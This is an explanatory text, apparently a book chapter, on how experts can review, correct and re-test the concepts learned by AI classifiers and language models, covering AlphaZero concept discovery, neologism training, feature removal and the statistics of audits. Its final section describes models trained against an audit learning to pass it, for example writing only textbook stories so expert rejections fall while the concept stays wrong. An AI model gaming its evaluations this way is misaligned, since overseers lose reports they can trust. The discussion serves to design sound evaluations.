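The experts should also judge a random sample, including items the AI judges agreed on. A sample of difficult items, like the one in *DECODE*, is useful for training a classifier but can't show how often the classifier is wrong. One of the three experts in that study suggested adding random checks. If an expert checked 100 randomly chosen spread verdicts and rejected 25, the true error rate would probably be between about 18% and 34%. The check would take less than two hours and give an estimate for the whole collection.

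Some of the random checks should come from items the AI judge rejected. In the psychologists' study, about 8% of the rejected features were valid, so a sample of 100 would have included about eight valid ones.

The expert should judge each item before seeing the AI verdict. The final workflow in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* reverses this order. One psychologist audits the model's verdicts, and three psychologists settle the uncertain cases. This saves time, but the first psychologist may be swayed by the model's verdict, and if that psychologist accepts a confident mistake, the other two will never see it. Another *DECODE* expert wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature responded. An expert could then try "coffin" on a supposed coffee feature instead of hoping that the word appears among the examples.

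Spread verdicts are best used to decide what an expert should look at next. If a claim depends on one feature, an expert should judge that feature. For example, a dermatologist should check a claim that a classifier's "irregular pigment" feature matches what dermatologists mean by the term.

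## What if the model's concept has no human counterpart?

A dermatologist who studies the images that activate a feature may see that they share a property that dermatology has no term for. The model may have made an error, picked up a regularity that holds only in its training data, or found a real distinction that people have not drawn. The last is possible only where something other than convention determines who is right. For example, a biopsy can show that a model was right about a melanoma when every dermatologist was wrong. But poets decide what a haiku is, so a model with a different concept of haiku can't be more correct than they are.

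### Testing an unfamiliar attribute

A pattern found only in one hospital's data should not predict biopsy results at another. Doctors know of no clear difference between men's and women's retinas, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists are no better than chance at telling them apart. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model that correctly identified the patient's recorded sex in 86.5% of photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. On 252 photographs from an eye hospital, it was right 78.6% of the time. Most of the drop came from patients with disease of the fovea, the centre of the retina, since accuracy for healthy eyes was 85.4%. The model had apparently learned a pattern that also exists outside its training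 data.

But data from elsewhere can contain the same coincidence. Women wear eyeliner in many countries, so a haemoglobin classifier that relied on it might do well at many hospitals.

Changing the attribute alone, as in a counterfactual pair, shows whether the model responds to it or to something that usually appears with it. But it doesn't show that the attribute matters outside the model, because adding a ruler to an image also raises the score of a model that relies on rulers. Checking with other models helps only a little. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, researchers altered images of tumour tissue to resemble a particular genetic type, and three other classifiers responded as intended. But the researchers had trained all three on the same collection of bowel-cancer images, so all three could have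 learned the same coincidental pattern.

Researchers can also test whether experts can learn the attribute. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests having people predict whether a machine concept applies to new cases and comparing their answers with the model's. Success shows that they understand the concept, but people could also learn to predict a concept that only detects rulers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring people to perform measurably better at the task itself after the machine teaches them. Dermatologists who have learned a real sign of melanoma should diagnose more cases correctly. If they don't improve, the sign might still be real but too subtle for people to see.

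### New concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a good subject for a teaching test because programs play better than people and a researcher can easily check whether a player finds the right move. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that its network still came to represent many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked.

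AlphaZero chooses a move by playing out many possible continuations and using its network to evaluate them. The researchers started from positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. In each position they compared the continuation it liked best with worse ones. If z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at some layer after t moves of the best continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activity after t moves of a worse one, they looked for a direction v that solves

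minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

The conditions require v to be at least as active throughout the better plan as in the worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of them at zero. As written, v = 0 would satisfy every condition, so a working version needs some margin between the two sides. For plans meant to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

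Many of these directions stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. For each direction, they collected prototypes, which are other positions that meet its conditions. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes, and tested it on the rest. For the concepts they kept, training on prototypes worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

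The second filter measured novelty. Let h₁, …, hₖ be the main directions in the network's activity when it processes grandmasters' games, and a₁, …, aₖ the main directions for AlphaZero's own games. The novelty score compares how well each set can reconstruct v:

min ‖v − Σβᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σγᵢaᵢ‖²,

where the computer chooses the weights βᵢ and γᵢ that give the smallest errors. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

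The score measures what grandmasters play, which may differ from what they know. An idea they understand but avoid, perhaps because it takes too long to calculate during a game, could count as new.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved four prototype puzzles for each of three or four concepts, with AlphaZero's move as the correct answer. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and final tests at random.

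| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, showed no change on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this average and this mix of rises and falls would have a standard error of at least 0.3. The evidence of improvement is therefore only moderately strong.

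In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black can drive it back to e3 by advancing a pawn to h6. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, and White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces. This sacrifice leaves White better only if the pawn is on h6; otherwise White is lost. In chess, researchers can change one thing and see whether the outcome changes, which they can't do with a patient's mole.

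The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two afterwards. Yet Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what this puzzle shares with another they give for the same concept, in which White prepares a risky pawn advance. A player may therefore learn to use a concept that nobody can put into words.

The grandmasters might also have improved because they learned that the puzzles had surprising answers. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it would affect grandmasters less than other players, because they routinely look for unobvious moves. A control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have tested this, but the study included such a comparison only for the computer student. Each grandmaster also saw different concepts, so a small improvement could reflect either a hard concept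 or a player who learned little. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

### Does a new concept need a new word?

In their 2025 paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can't understand AI with existing words alone. People coin words such as "doomscrolling" to avoid explaining the same idea repeatedly. A useful word is general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative. A full account of a network's calculations is too detailed, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague. Words can also be combined, so a person could ask for an answer that is "good" in the model's sense, but short.

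A new word may also discourage false assumptions. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a separate name, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody yet understands.

Hewitt and colleagues think that models with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack, though some people expect the concepts of models and humans to converge as models improve. They concede that existing words may be enough to describe such concepts if the descriptions are long enough, but consider this too cumbersome. That makes new words look more like a convenience than a necessity.

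People can describe some of a model's discoveries in existing words. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. An algorithm that saw only defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. People who compared synthetic faces that the algorithm rated differently noticed two attributes, which the researchers called "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced". The researchers report that neither demographics nor existing psychology explained these findings, and that even experts had not known of them. An attribute can predict a decision without being a good reason for it, as in this case, where grooming should not determine who goes to jail.

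Putting a chess idea into words is harder, at least for language models. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) scored models' explanations of chess moves by whether their ideas applied to new positions. The models did poorly, often because they described superficial facts about the board. The average score nearly tripled when the models had to look for properties that appeared in one continuation but not the other.

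### Asking a model what its word means

Researchers can train a new word into a language model and then ask the model to explain it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma 3, a small open model from Google. They changed only the list of numbers that represents the new word. The training examples were requests that used the word, followed by answers of the kind it stood for, such as one-sentence answers. The training included no definition, but the model described a word trained on wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

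To check an explanation, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured how far the model's behaviour moved towards the training examples:

(x − base)/(training − base),

where x is the score with the explanation, "base" is the model's usual score and "training" is the score of the examples. Across seven concepts, the new words averaged 92%, long explanations 83%, and the first one-word synonym the model offered only 25%. Another model wrote the long explanations by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire.

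A word can work as a synonym for a model even if people see no connection between it and the concept. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym. An explanation can therefore pass their check without helping a person understand the concept, so a review would still need to test whether experts can apply the explanation to new cases.

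The seven concepts were also human ones, such as flattery and brevity. Another word came closer to naming a machine concept, since it stood for answers that were more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the word, compared with 28% when given five examples. But this experiment tested whether the word controlled Gemma's answers, not whether Gemma could explain the word.

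Later work gives more reasons for caution. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained a word for child-friendly answers and asked Mistral 7B, another open model, to explain it. The model sometimes answered with invented words such as "poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these words, which a reader could mistake for names of new concepts, were failed attempts to produce the trained word. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a model to describe prompts made of learned numbers instead of words. Its descriptions kept only 32% of the original prompts' performance on average.

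### Patterns that experts talk themselves into

An expert's sense of having found a new concept is weak evidence that one exists. Annotators found themes even in the top sentences for random directions in BERT, and raters' confidence about vision features did not reliably predict their accuracy. Medical training could make the problem worse, because a specialist can think of a plausible mechanism for many coincidences. Giving a pattern a new name avoids assuming that it matches a familiar concept, but can make a loose collection of examples seem like a single concept. The grandmasters' scores are better evidence than their descriptions of AlphaZero's ideas as "clever" and "very nice", because they knew that a stronger player had produced those ideas.

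It is also hard to check a model's use of a concept that nobody can define. Suppose a classifier calls a mole malignant because of a pattern its developers call "ridging". If ridging is defined only as whatever activates the classifier's feature, the classifier can never be wrong about it, and neither a patient nor a regulator can challenge how it applies the term. A regulator could still require evidence that ridging predicts biopsy results at new hospitals. That evidence would justify relying on ridging for similar patients, but without a stated rule it would be hard to foresee where the predictions might fail.

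### Recording "I do not recognise this"

A review form should offer "I do not recognise this" as a separate verdict from "can't tell". An expert who can't tell whether a blurred image shows a melanoma has a concept in mind but too little information. An expert who doesn't recognise a pattern may see it perfectly well but have no concept for it. In that case, the expert should also record:

- what the pattern looks like and where it appears, in the expert's own words
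- the nearest existing term, and how the example differs from it
- whether it could be an artefact of how the example was made
- which other examples in the review share it.

Making experts choose from existing terms would hide a concept that has no human counterpart. Suppose 12 of 60 generated melanomas have the same unfamiliar pale ridges, and the form offers only "melanoma", "another skin disease" and "badly drawn". The experts might put four of the 12 under each heading. The results would look like a few drawing errors, a few wrong diagnoses and some careless reviewing, and nobody would learn that all 12 images had the same ridges. DeGrave and colleagues avoided this by letting dermatologists use their own words.

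The researcher can then give the 60 images to another expert, who hasn't read the first one's notes, and ask for any that seem to belong together. If the second expert picks out roughly the same 12, the pattern is at least visible to more than one person. To test whether the pattern is useful, the researcher could have one group of dermatologists study real photographs with and without the ridges, along with the biopsy results, while another group studies the same number of randomly chosen photographs with their results. Both groups would then diagnose new cases.

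Until someone has run such tests, the researcher should report the number of unrecognised examples separately. Adding them to the rejections would treat a possible discovery as an error, and leaving them out would make the model's concept seem closer to the experts' than it is.

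## How can the experts' corrections be used in training?

A review gives the researcher rejected examples and the experts' reasons for rejecting them. Only some of those reasons mean the model's concept needs to change, so the researcher should sort the examples by reason before training on any of them.

| Expert's reason | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The example breaks the written rule | Corrected examples, or training that stops the model relying on a spurious attribute |
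| The idea is right, but a figure or detail is wrong | Practice at the skill that failed, or a tool such as a syllable counter |
| The example ignores a condition in the prompt | A clearer prompt, or training in following instructions |
| The example leaves out something the expert needs to know | A prompt that asks for the missing information |
| The expert doesn't recognise the pattern | No training until someone has tested whether the pattern is useful |

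Confusing the reasons experts reject examples can make a model worse. Suppose an expert rejects a story about the sunk cost fallacy because its arithmetic is wrong, although the character does commit the fallacy. If the researcher labels the story as a non-example of the fallacy in the training data, the model learns to exclude a real case. When experts disagree about a story, the researcher needs to use soft targets, such as the share of experts who accepted it, or choose a jury whose judgments will set the label.

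### Corrected examples

The simplest way to correct a model's concept is to add three kinds of examples to the training data: the rejected examples labeled as non-instances, edited versions of them labeled as instances, and human-made instances that the model had missed.

Suppose a model is asked for an example of the sunk cost fallacy and writes a story about a man who keeps going to an evening class he dislikes because he needs the certificate for a job. An expert rejects the story because the man has a good reason to continue, then changes that reason to the fee he has already paid. The two versions have the same subject, style and length, so the model can tell them apart only by the man's reason. If the expert had written a new story instead, the model might have learned that examples of the fallacy are longer or mention money more often.

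A classifier can learn from such pairs directly. For a language model that writes the stories, developers often use a preference loss. If s(y) is the log-probability that the model writes text y in response to the prompt, y⁺ is the edited version and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

L = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss is 0.69 when the model is equally likely to write either version, and 0.13 when it is about seven times as likely to write the edited one.

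Corrections work much better when they contradict the model's mistake. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on pictures in which cars carried a small added mark. Adding the mark to pictures of other things changed the classifier's answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a classifier that had never seen the mark. The researchers then continued the training with correctly named pictures of marked other things and unmarked cars, and the figure fell by 23.4 percentage points, to about 10%. When they used the same pictures without marks, it fell by only 8.7 points. All five repetitions gave results in the same direction, but even after the better treatment, the classifier was about eight times as sensitive to the mark as one that had never learned it.

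Another of their experiments suggests why missed instances are especially valuable. A program that chose its own experiments had wrongly ranked region A above region B, which was better but small and remote. In 19 runs with this mistake, adding up to ten random observations never corrected it. A single observation near B corrected 13 runs, and five corrected all 19. The examples a model generates come from regions it already covers, so only cases from elsewhere can reveal what it has missed. But in both experiments the researchers knew which error they were correcting, whereas in a review the experts have to find it first.

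An edit also has to remove the whole problem. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compares six ways of correcting image classifiers, one of which adds edited copies of the training images. In one test using handwritten digits, a grey square in each training image indicated the correct answer. Adding copies without the square raised accuracy by 20 points on images where the square did not indicate the answer, but adding copies that still had part of the square raised it by only 6.7 points. Similarly, a dermatologist who erased only half of each ruler from melanoma photographs might improve a classifier only slightly.

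### Penalising the wrong reasons

Experts can also tell a model which parts of an input should not affect its answer. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, developed a way to build this into the training loss. For each training image n, an expert marks the irrelevant pixels, such as those of a ruler. Let Aₙᵢ be 1 if pixel i is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Apart from a small standard penalty on large weights, training minimises

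L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)².

The first part is cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier. ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second part contains the input gradient, which measures how much the model's log-probabilities would change if pixel xₙᵢ changed slightly. Squaring the gradient penalises both increases and decreases, and the penalty applies only to marked pixels.

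Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about the same size. If λ is much larger than that, the model stops learning the task and guesses. Researchers normally choose a setting such as λ by checking accuracy on held-back data, but that fails here because a model that uses the rulers will score best if the held-back photographs have them too.

The researchers tested the method on images of digits with grey squares whose shade revealed the digit during training. An ordinary network got only 55% of the test digits right when the shade was random. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy rose to 96%, the same as on unaltered digits. In a simpler task with two possible rules, marking about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, switched the network from one rule to the other. Fifty were enough if every batch of training data included marked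 examples.

When experts can't say in advance which parts of the input are irrelevant, Ross and colleagues train one network, mark whatever it relied on most as irrelevant, and train another that must base its answers on something else. After several rounds, an expert can choose the network that relies on the most sensible features. On the altered digits, the second network was already no longer misled by the squares.

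The penalty has two weaknesses for expert review. First, the gradient measures only the effect of small changes. If a model gives any picture with a ruler a nearly 100% probability of melanoma, slightly altering the ruler's pixels may not change the prediction, so the penalty could be close to zero even though removing the ruler would reverse the answer. Second, the expert needs a region to mark. Dermatologists could mark a ruler but not the pink lighting that affected two of the melanoma classifiers, because it covered the whole image.

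In the 2022 comparison, most methods in this family worked well on digits and on small pictures of clothing. On skin photographs with coloured patches, none of the six methods beat an ordinary network's test accuracy of 88.4%. The researchers found signs of other spurious attributes in these photographs, such as dark corners, that their feedback hadn't covered.

### Telling a model which parts to forget

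Marking pixels image by image takes a long time. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, let a reviewer reject a visual part once for a whole class, or for every class. Their method, ProtoPDebug, works on a kind of classifier that compares parts of an image with a small set of stored parts, called prototypes, and adds up the matches. For each prototype, the reviewer sees the training images that match it best and can mark the matching part as one to forget or one to keep. The program stores a cut-out of the part, and training then minimises

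L = L₀ + λ₁ · (1/v) Σ max a(p, f) − λ₂ · (1/v) Σ min a(p, g).

L₀ is the classifier's usual loss, and the sums run over its v classes. The function a(p, f) measures how strongly a prototype p matches a forbidden cut-out f, and the second term penalises the strongest match in each class. The third term rewards strengthening the weakest match with a cut-out g that the reviewer wants to keep, which helps prevent the model from losing good parts along with bad ones. Because the forbidden cut-outs stay in the loss, the model is less likely to relearn those parts later.

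The researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of three of the five bird species. With three cut-outs, one for each square, the classifier performed as well as one trained on clean photographs. An older method that penalised irrelevant pixels did not reach that level even when every training image was marked.

On unaltered photographs, the classifier had learned to use branches and sky. After the reviewer rejected the branches for one species, the classifier began using a chain in the same photographs, and removing that took another round. Because correcting one spurious attribute can lead a model to adopt another, it makes sense to plan for several rounds of review. Average F1 across five species rose from 0.56 to 0.62. On chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 on images from other collections, a large improvement but still a poor score.

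### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

Experts can also judge a model's internal features, which may represent attributes that have no fixed place in the input. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced a method for this called SHIFT. It finds the features that contribute most to a classifier's answers. A person inspects each one, and SHIFT sets the activity of the irrelevant ones to zero. The developer can then train the edited classifier a little further on the original data.

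The researchers tested SHIFT on short biographies, using a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could label every training example correctly by learning gender instead of profession. SHIFT found 67 features relevant to the classifier's predictions. The researchers read texts that activated each feature, looked at which words it made the model more or less likely to produce, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession.

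They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table shows how often its answers matched the person's profession, how often they matched the gender that went with each profession in training, and its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the gender column.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
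|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier came close to one trained on balanced data, although SHIFT had used no biographies of male nurses or female professors. The further training used the same one-sided biographies, so the classifier could have learned to rely on gender again, but it didn't. For comparison, the researchers used the balanced data to find the 55 features most involved in predicting gender. Removing those features gave the same accuracy for profession but only 62.9% for the worst group, so human judgment did at least as well as a method that used the balanced data. SHIFT didn't work with neurons, because essentially none of them were interpretable.

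The researchers judged the features themselves, and anyone can tell that gender is irrelevant to being a nurse. Relevance is harder to judge for specialist concepts. For example, a dermatologist who judged the brown spots around a lesion irrelevant might remove a feature that carries information about melanoma.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, search for features without the repeated experiments on the model that earlier methods needed. They record the activity of the model's features once and fit a regression that predicts the answer from as few features as possible. On a test of whether a classifier works on data unlike its training data, they got comparable accuracy with much less computation. But a regression can select features that accompany the answer without affecting it, so it would make sense to switch a feature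 off and check that the answers change before asking an expert to review it.

Other successors have replaced the person with a language model. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders, with a language model judging the features. Scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a descendant of that test, in which a higher score means that the spurious attribute is stored separately enough to be removed without damaging the intended concept. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated descriptions of 4,096 directions in CLIP by how closely they related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers removed every direction that scored 3 or more out of 5. A language model can probably recognise a background well enough, but these studies don't show that it could decide which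 skin features matter for melanoma.

### Choosing what to ask next

Experts can judge only a limited number of cases, so a researcher may want to choose the ones most likely to change the model. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method called ReQueST, which makes up cases for this purpose. They designed it to teach a program which behaviour people consider good, neutral or unsafe, but the same idea could apply to other concepts. The method searches for the case τ that maximises

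J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is how plausible the case is according to a generative model, and J(τ) is how useful a verdict on it should be. ReQueST uses four versions of J, which look for:

- cases on which several copies of the model disagree
- cases with the highest predicted score, which may be non-instances that the model wrongly accepts
- cases with the lowest predicted score, to check what the model most firmly rejects
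- cases unlike any that people have judged so far.

In one test, a program had to steer around a trap that was far from its starting point during training. With ReQueST, people could give verdicts on the trap without the program ever entering it, and the trained program always avoided it. Programs that learned only from verdicts on their own movements failed 75% of the time when they later started near the trap.

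These experiments used simulated people who judged every case correctly, however strange. Real people can be very inconsistent about strange cases, as Baum and Lang found, so a review with real experts would probably need a higher λ to keep the cases plausible. The best λ also varied between tasks. The researchers designed the navigation task to require implausible cases, while a car-racing game worked best with plausible ones.

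Reddy and colleagues also suggest stopping the questions once the model's highest-scoring cases look right to the person judging them and the cases that the copies disagree on are ones that people find hard too. For the sunk cost fallacy, the model's uncertain cases might then include the student with one term left, but not someone sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket.

### Training a model to match its own judgments

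Some methods use few expert verdicts or none, because they train a model to generate what it already judges to be correct. A recent one, from July 2026, is FLORA, the method in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. It first corrects for how common an answer is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct names for the same event, but a model is much more likely to write the first. FLORA therefore scores an answer y by

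s(y) = log p(y | request for a correct answer) − log p(y | request for an incorrect answer).

A rare phrase is improbable after either request, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of its rarity. FLORA then has the model judge two answers and applies the preference loss given earlier, with the more favourably judged answer as y⁺.

On programming problems, the better of FLORA's two versions raised the correlation between the generation scores and the judgments of Google's Gemma 4 from 0.22 to 0.76. The chance that a correct program scored higher than an incorrect one rose from 73% to 94%, without the model's judgments becoming less accurate. For another model, ordinary training on correct answers did better than FLORA on the same problems. The researchers tested only how a model ranked a fixed set of answers, so they didn't show that the answer it would give had improved.

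The method depends on the judgments being right. For the model with the 5-8-5 rule for haiku, a 5-8-5 poem would become y⁺ and a real haiku y⁻. If the model had sometimes written correct haikus despite this rule, training on this pair would make it write fewer.

The researchers limited this problem by using only models whose judgments ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more than 65% of the time. A model that only just qualified would still get about a third of such pairs wrong. FLORA can also include answers whose correctness is known, and it drops pairs in which the model's ranking contradicts what is known. This information came from automatic tests for programs and partly from AI judges for some of the other tasks. For melanomas or haikus, it would have to come from experts, who should check a sample of the model's rankings before training starts.

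### Has the concept changed, or only the reviewed examples?

After training, a model may produce better examples because its concept has changed or because it has learned to avoid the examples that the experts rejected. A second review can distinguish between these explanations only if it differs from the first. It should at least use new prompts, but giving the model a different task is a stronger test. If the training used stories written on request, the researcher could have the model edit human-written stories to change whether they fit the concept, or classify cases that experts wrote without its help.

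New experts are useful because a model trained on three psychologists' verdicts may have learned those psychologists' habits. If a second panel using the same written rule rejects many examples that the first panel would accept, the training has fitted the first panel too closely.

Testing on data from another source can expose a coincidence that the training and test data share. Zhang, Ren and colleagues selected chest X-rays so that every image of an enlarged heart had one kind of view and every normal image had another. A classifier trained on these images was right 97.9% of the time on held-back images with the same coincidence, but only about 40% of the time when the researchers swapped the views. A corrected melanoma classifier should therefore be tested on photographs from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

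The researcher should also test unrelated concepts, because training a model on one concept can damage others. Zhang, Ren and colleagues trained an open language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on wrong answers to maths problems about percentages and fractions, mixed with right answers to other problems. Its accuracy on the other problems fell from 77% to about 70%. Correct training can do less harm. When the researchers gave the pictures of marked objects to a classifier that had never relied on the mark, they saw no evident damage. After correcting a model's concept of sunk cost, a researcher could check nearby concepts, such as overconfidence, and distant ones, such as haiku.

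To check whether the experts' feedback caused the improvement, the researcher can train a control copy of the model on the same examples with the verdicts randomly reassigned. In the 2022 comparison, one method raised accuracy on the altered digits by 18.2 points with correct feedback and by 17.8 points with arbitrary feedback, so almost all of the benefit must have come from some other effect of the training.

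### How large an improvement is convincing?

Suppose the experts rejected 6 of 60 examples before training and 2 of 60 new ones afterwards. The rejection rate has fallen from 10% to 3%, which sounds like a success. Fisher's exact test asks how often such a difference would arise by chance. If training had changed nothing, the 8 rejected examples would be scattered at random over the 120. The probability that exactly k of them fall in the second set is

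P(k) = C(60, k) · C(60, 8 − k) / C(120, 8),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as 6 and 2, in either direction, gives p ≈ 0.27. A useless training method would produce a difference this large more than a quarter of the time.

A fall from 6 rejections to 1 would give p ≈ 0.11, and only a fall to 0 would give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 (about 0.03). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 10% to 3.3%, the researcher would need about 250 examples from each version of the model. At two minutes per example, reviewing all 500 would take each expert about 17 hours. If several examples share a prompt, the researcher would need even more examples.

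A comparison with the original review can also overstate the benefit of training, because researchers tend to correct the concepts that did worst, and some of those did badly by chance. If a model has a true rejection rate of 5% on each of 12 concepts, about one of the 12 will probably show 6 or more rejections in 60 examples. A second review of that concept would find about 3 on average, even without any training. The experts should therefore judge new examples from the old and new versions of the model together, in random order and without knowing which version wrote each one.

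### When the audit becomes the training target

An audit is less informative once a developer has trained the model to pass it. For example, in the 2022 comparison, one method penalised a classifier whenever a kind of heatmap called Grad-CAM highlighted the coloured patches in skin photographs. Grad-CAM's score for how strongly it highlighted the patches fell from 35.2% to 0.9%, so a researcher who had checked only Grad-CAM would have thought the problem was solved. But the score for LIME, a kind of heatmap that the training hadn't used, fell only from 63.6% to 34.7%, and the classifier's accuracy stayed the same.

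LIME may exaggerate what remains, since on the altered digits it still gave a score of about 32% for a classifier whose accuracy had fully recovered. Even so, the gap between the two scores shows why the heatmap used in training can't also serve as the final check.

The same thing can happen with generated examples. If a developer rewards a model whenever psychologists accept its stories about the sunk cost fallacy, the model can earn the reward most reliably by writing only textbook stories. The rejection rate could fall to zero while the model still misclassified the student with one term left. A low rejection rate would have been some evidence of a sound concept before the training, but afterwards it might show only that the model had learned which stories psychologists accept.

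To keep an independent check, the researcher can hold back one method of generating examples, one panel of experts and one set of human-made cases. None of these should influence training, including the choice between versions of a model. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, all with a true rejection rate of 10%, and has experts review 60 examples from each. There is about a 42% chance that at least one version will get two rejections or fewer. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the apparent improvement will be due entirely to selection. The chosen version therefore needs a new review with the held-back material. If it fails and the developer uses those verdicts for more training, the next review will need new material.
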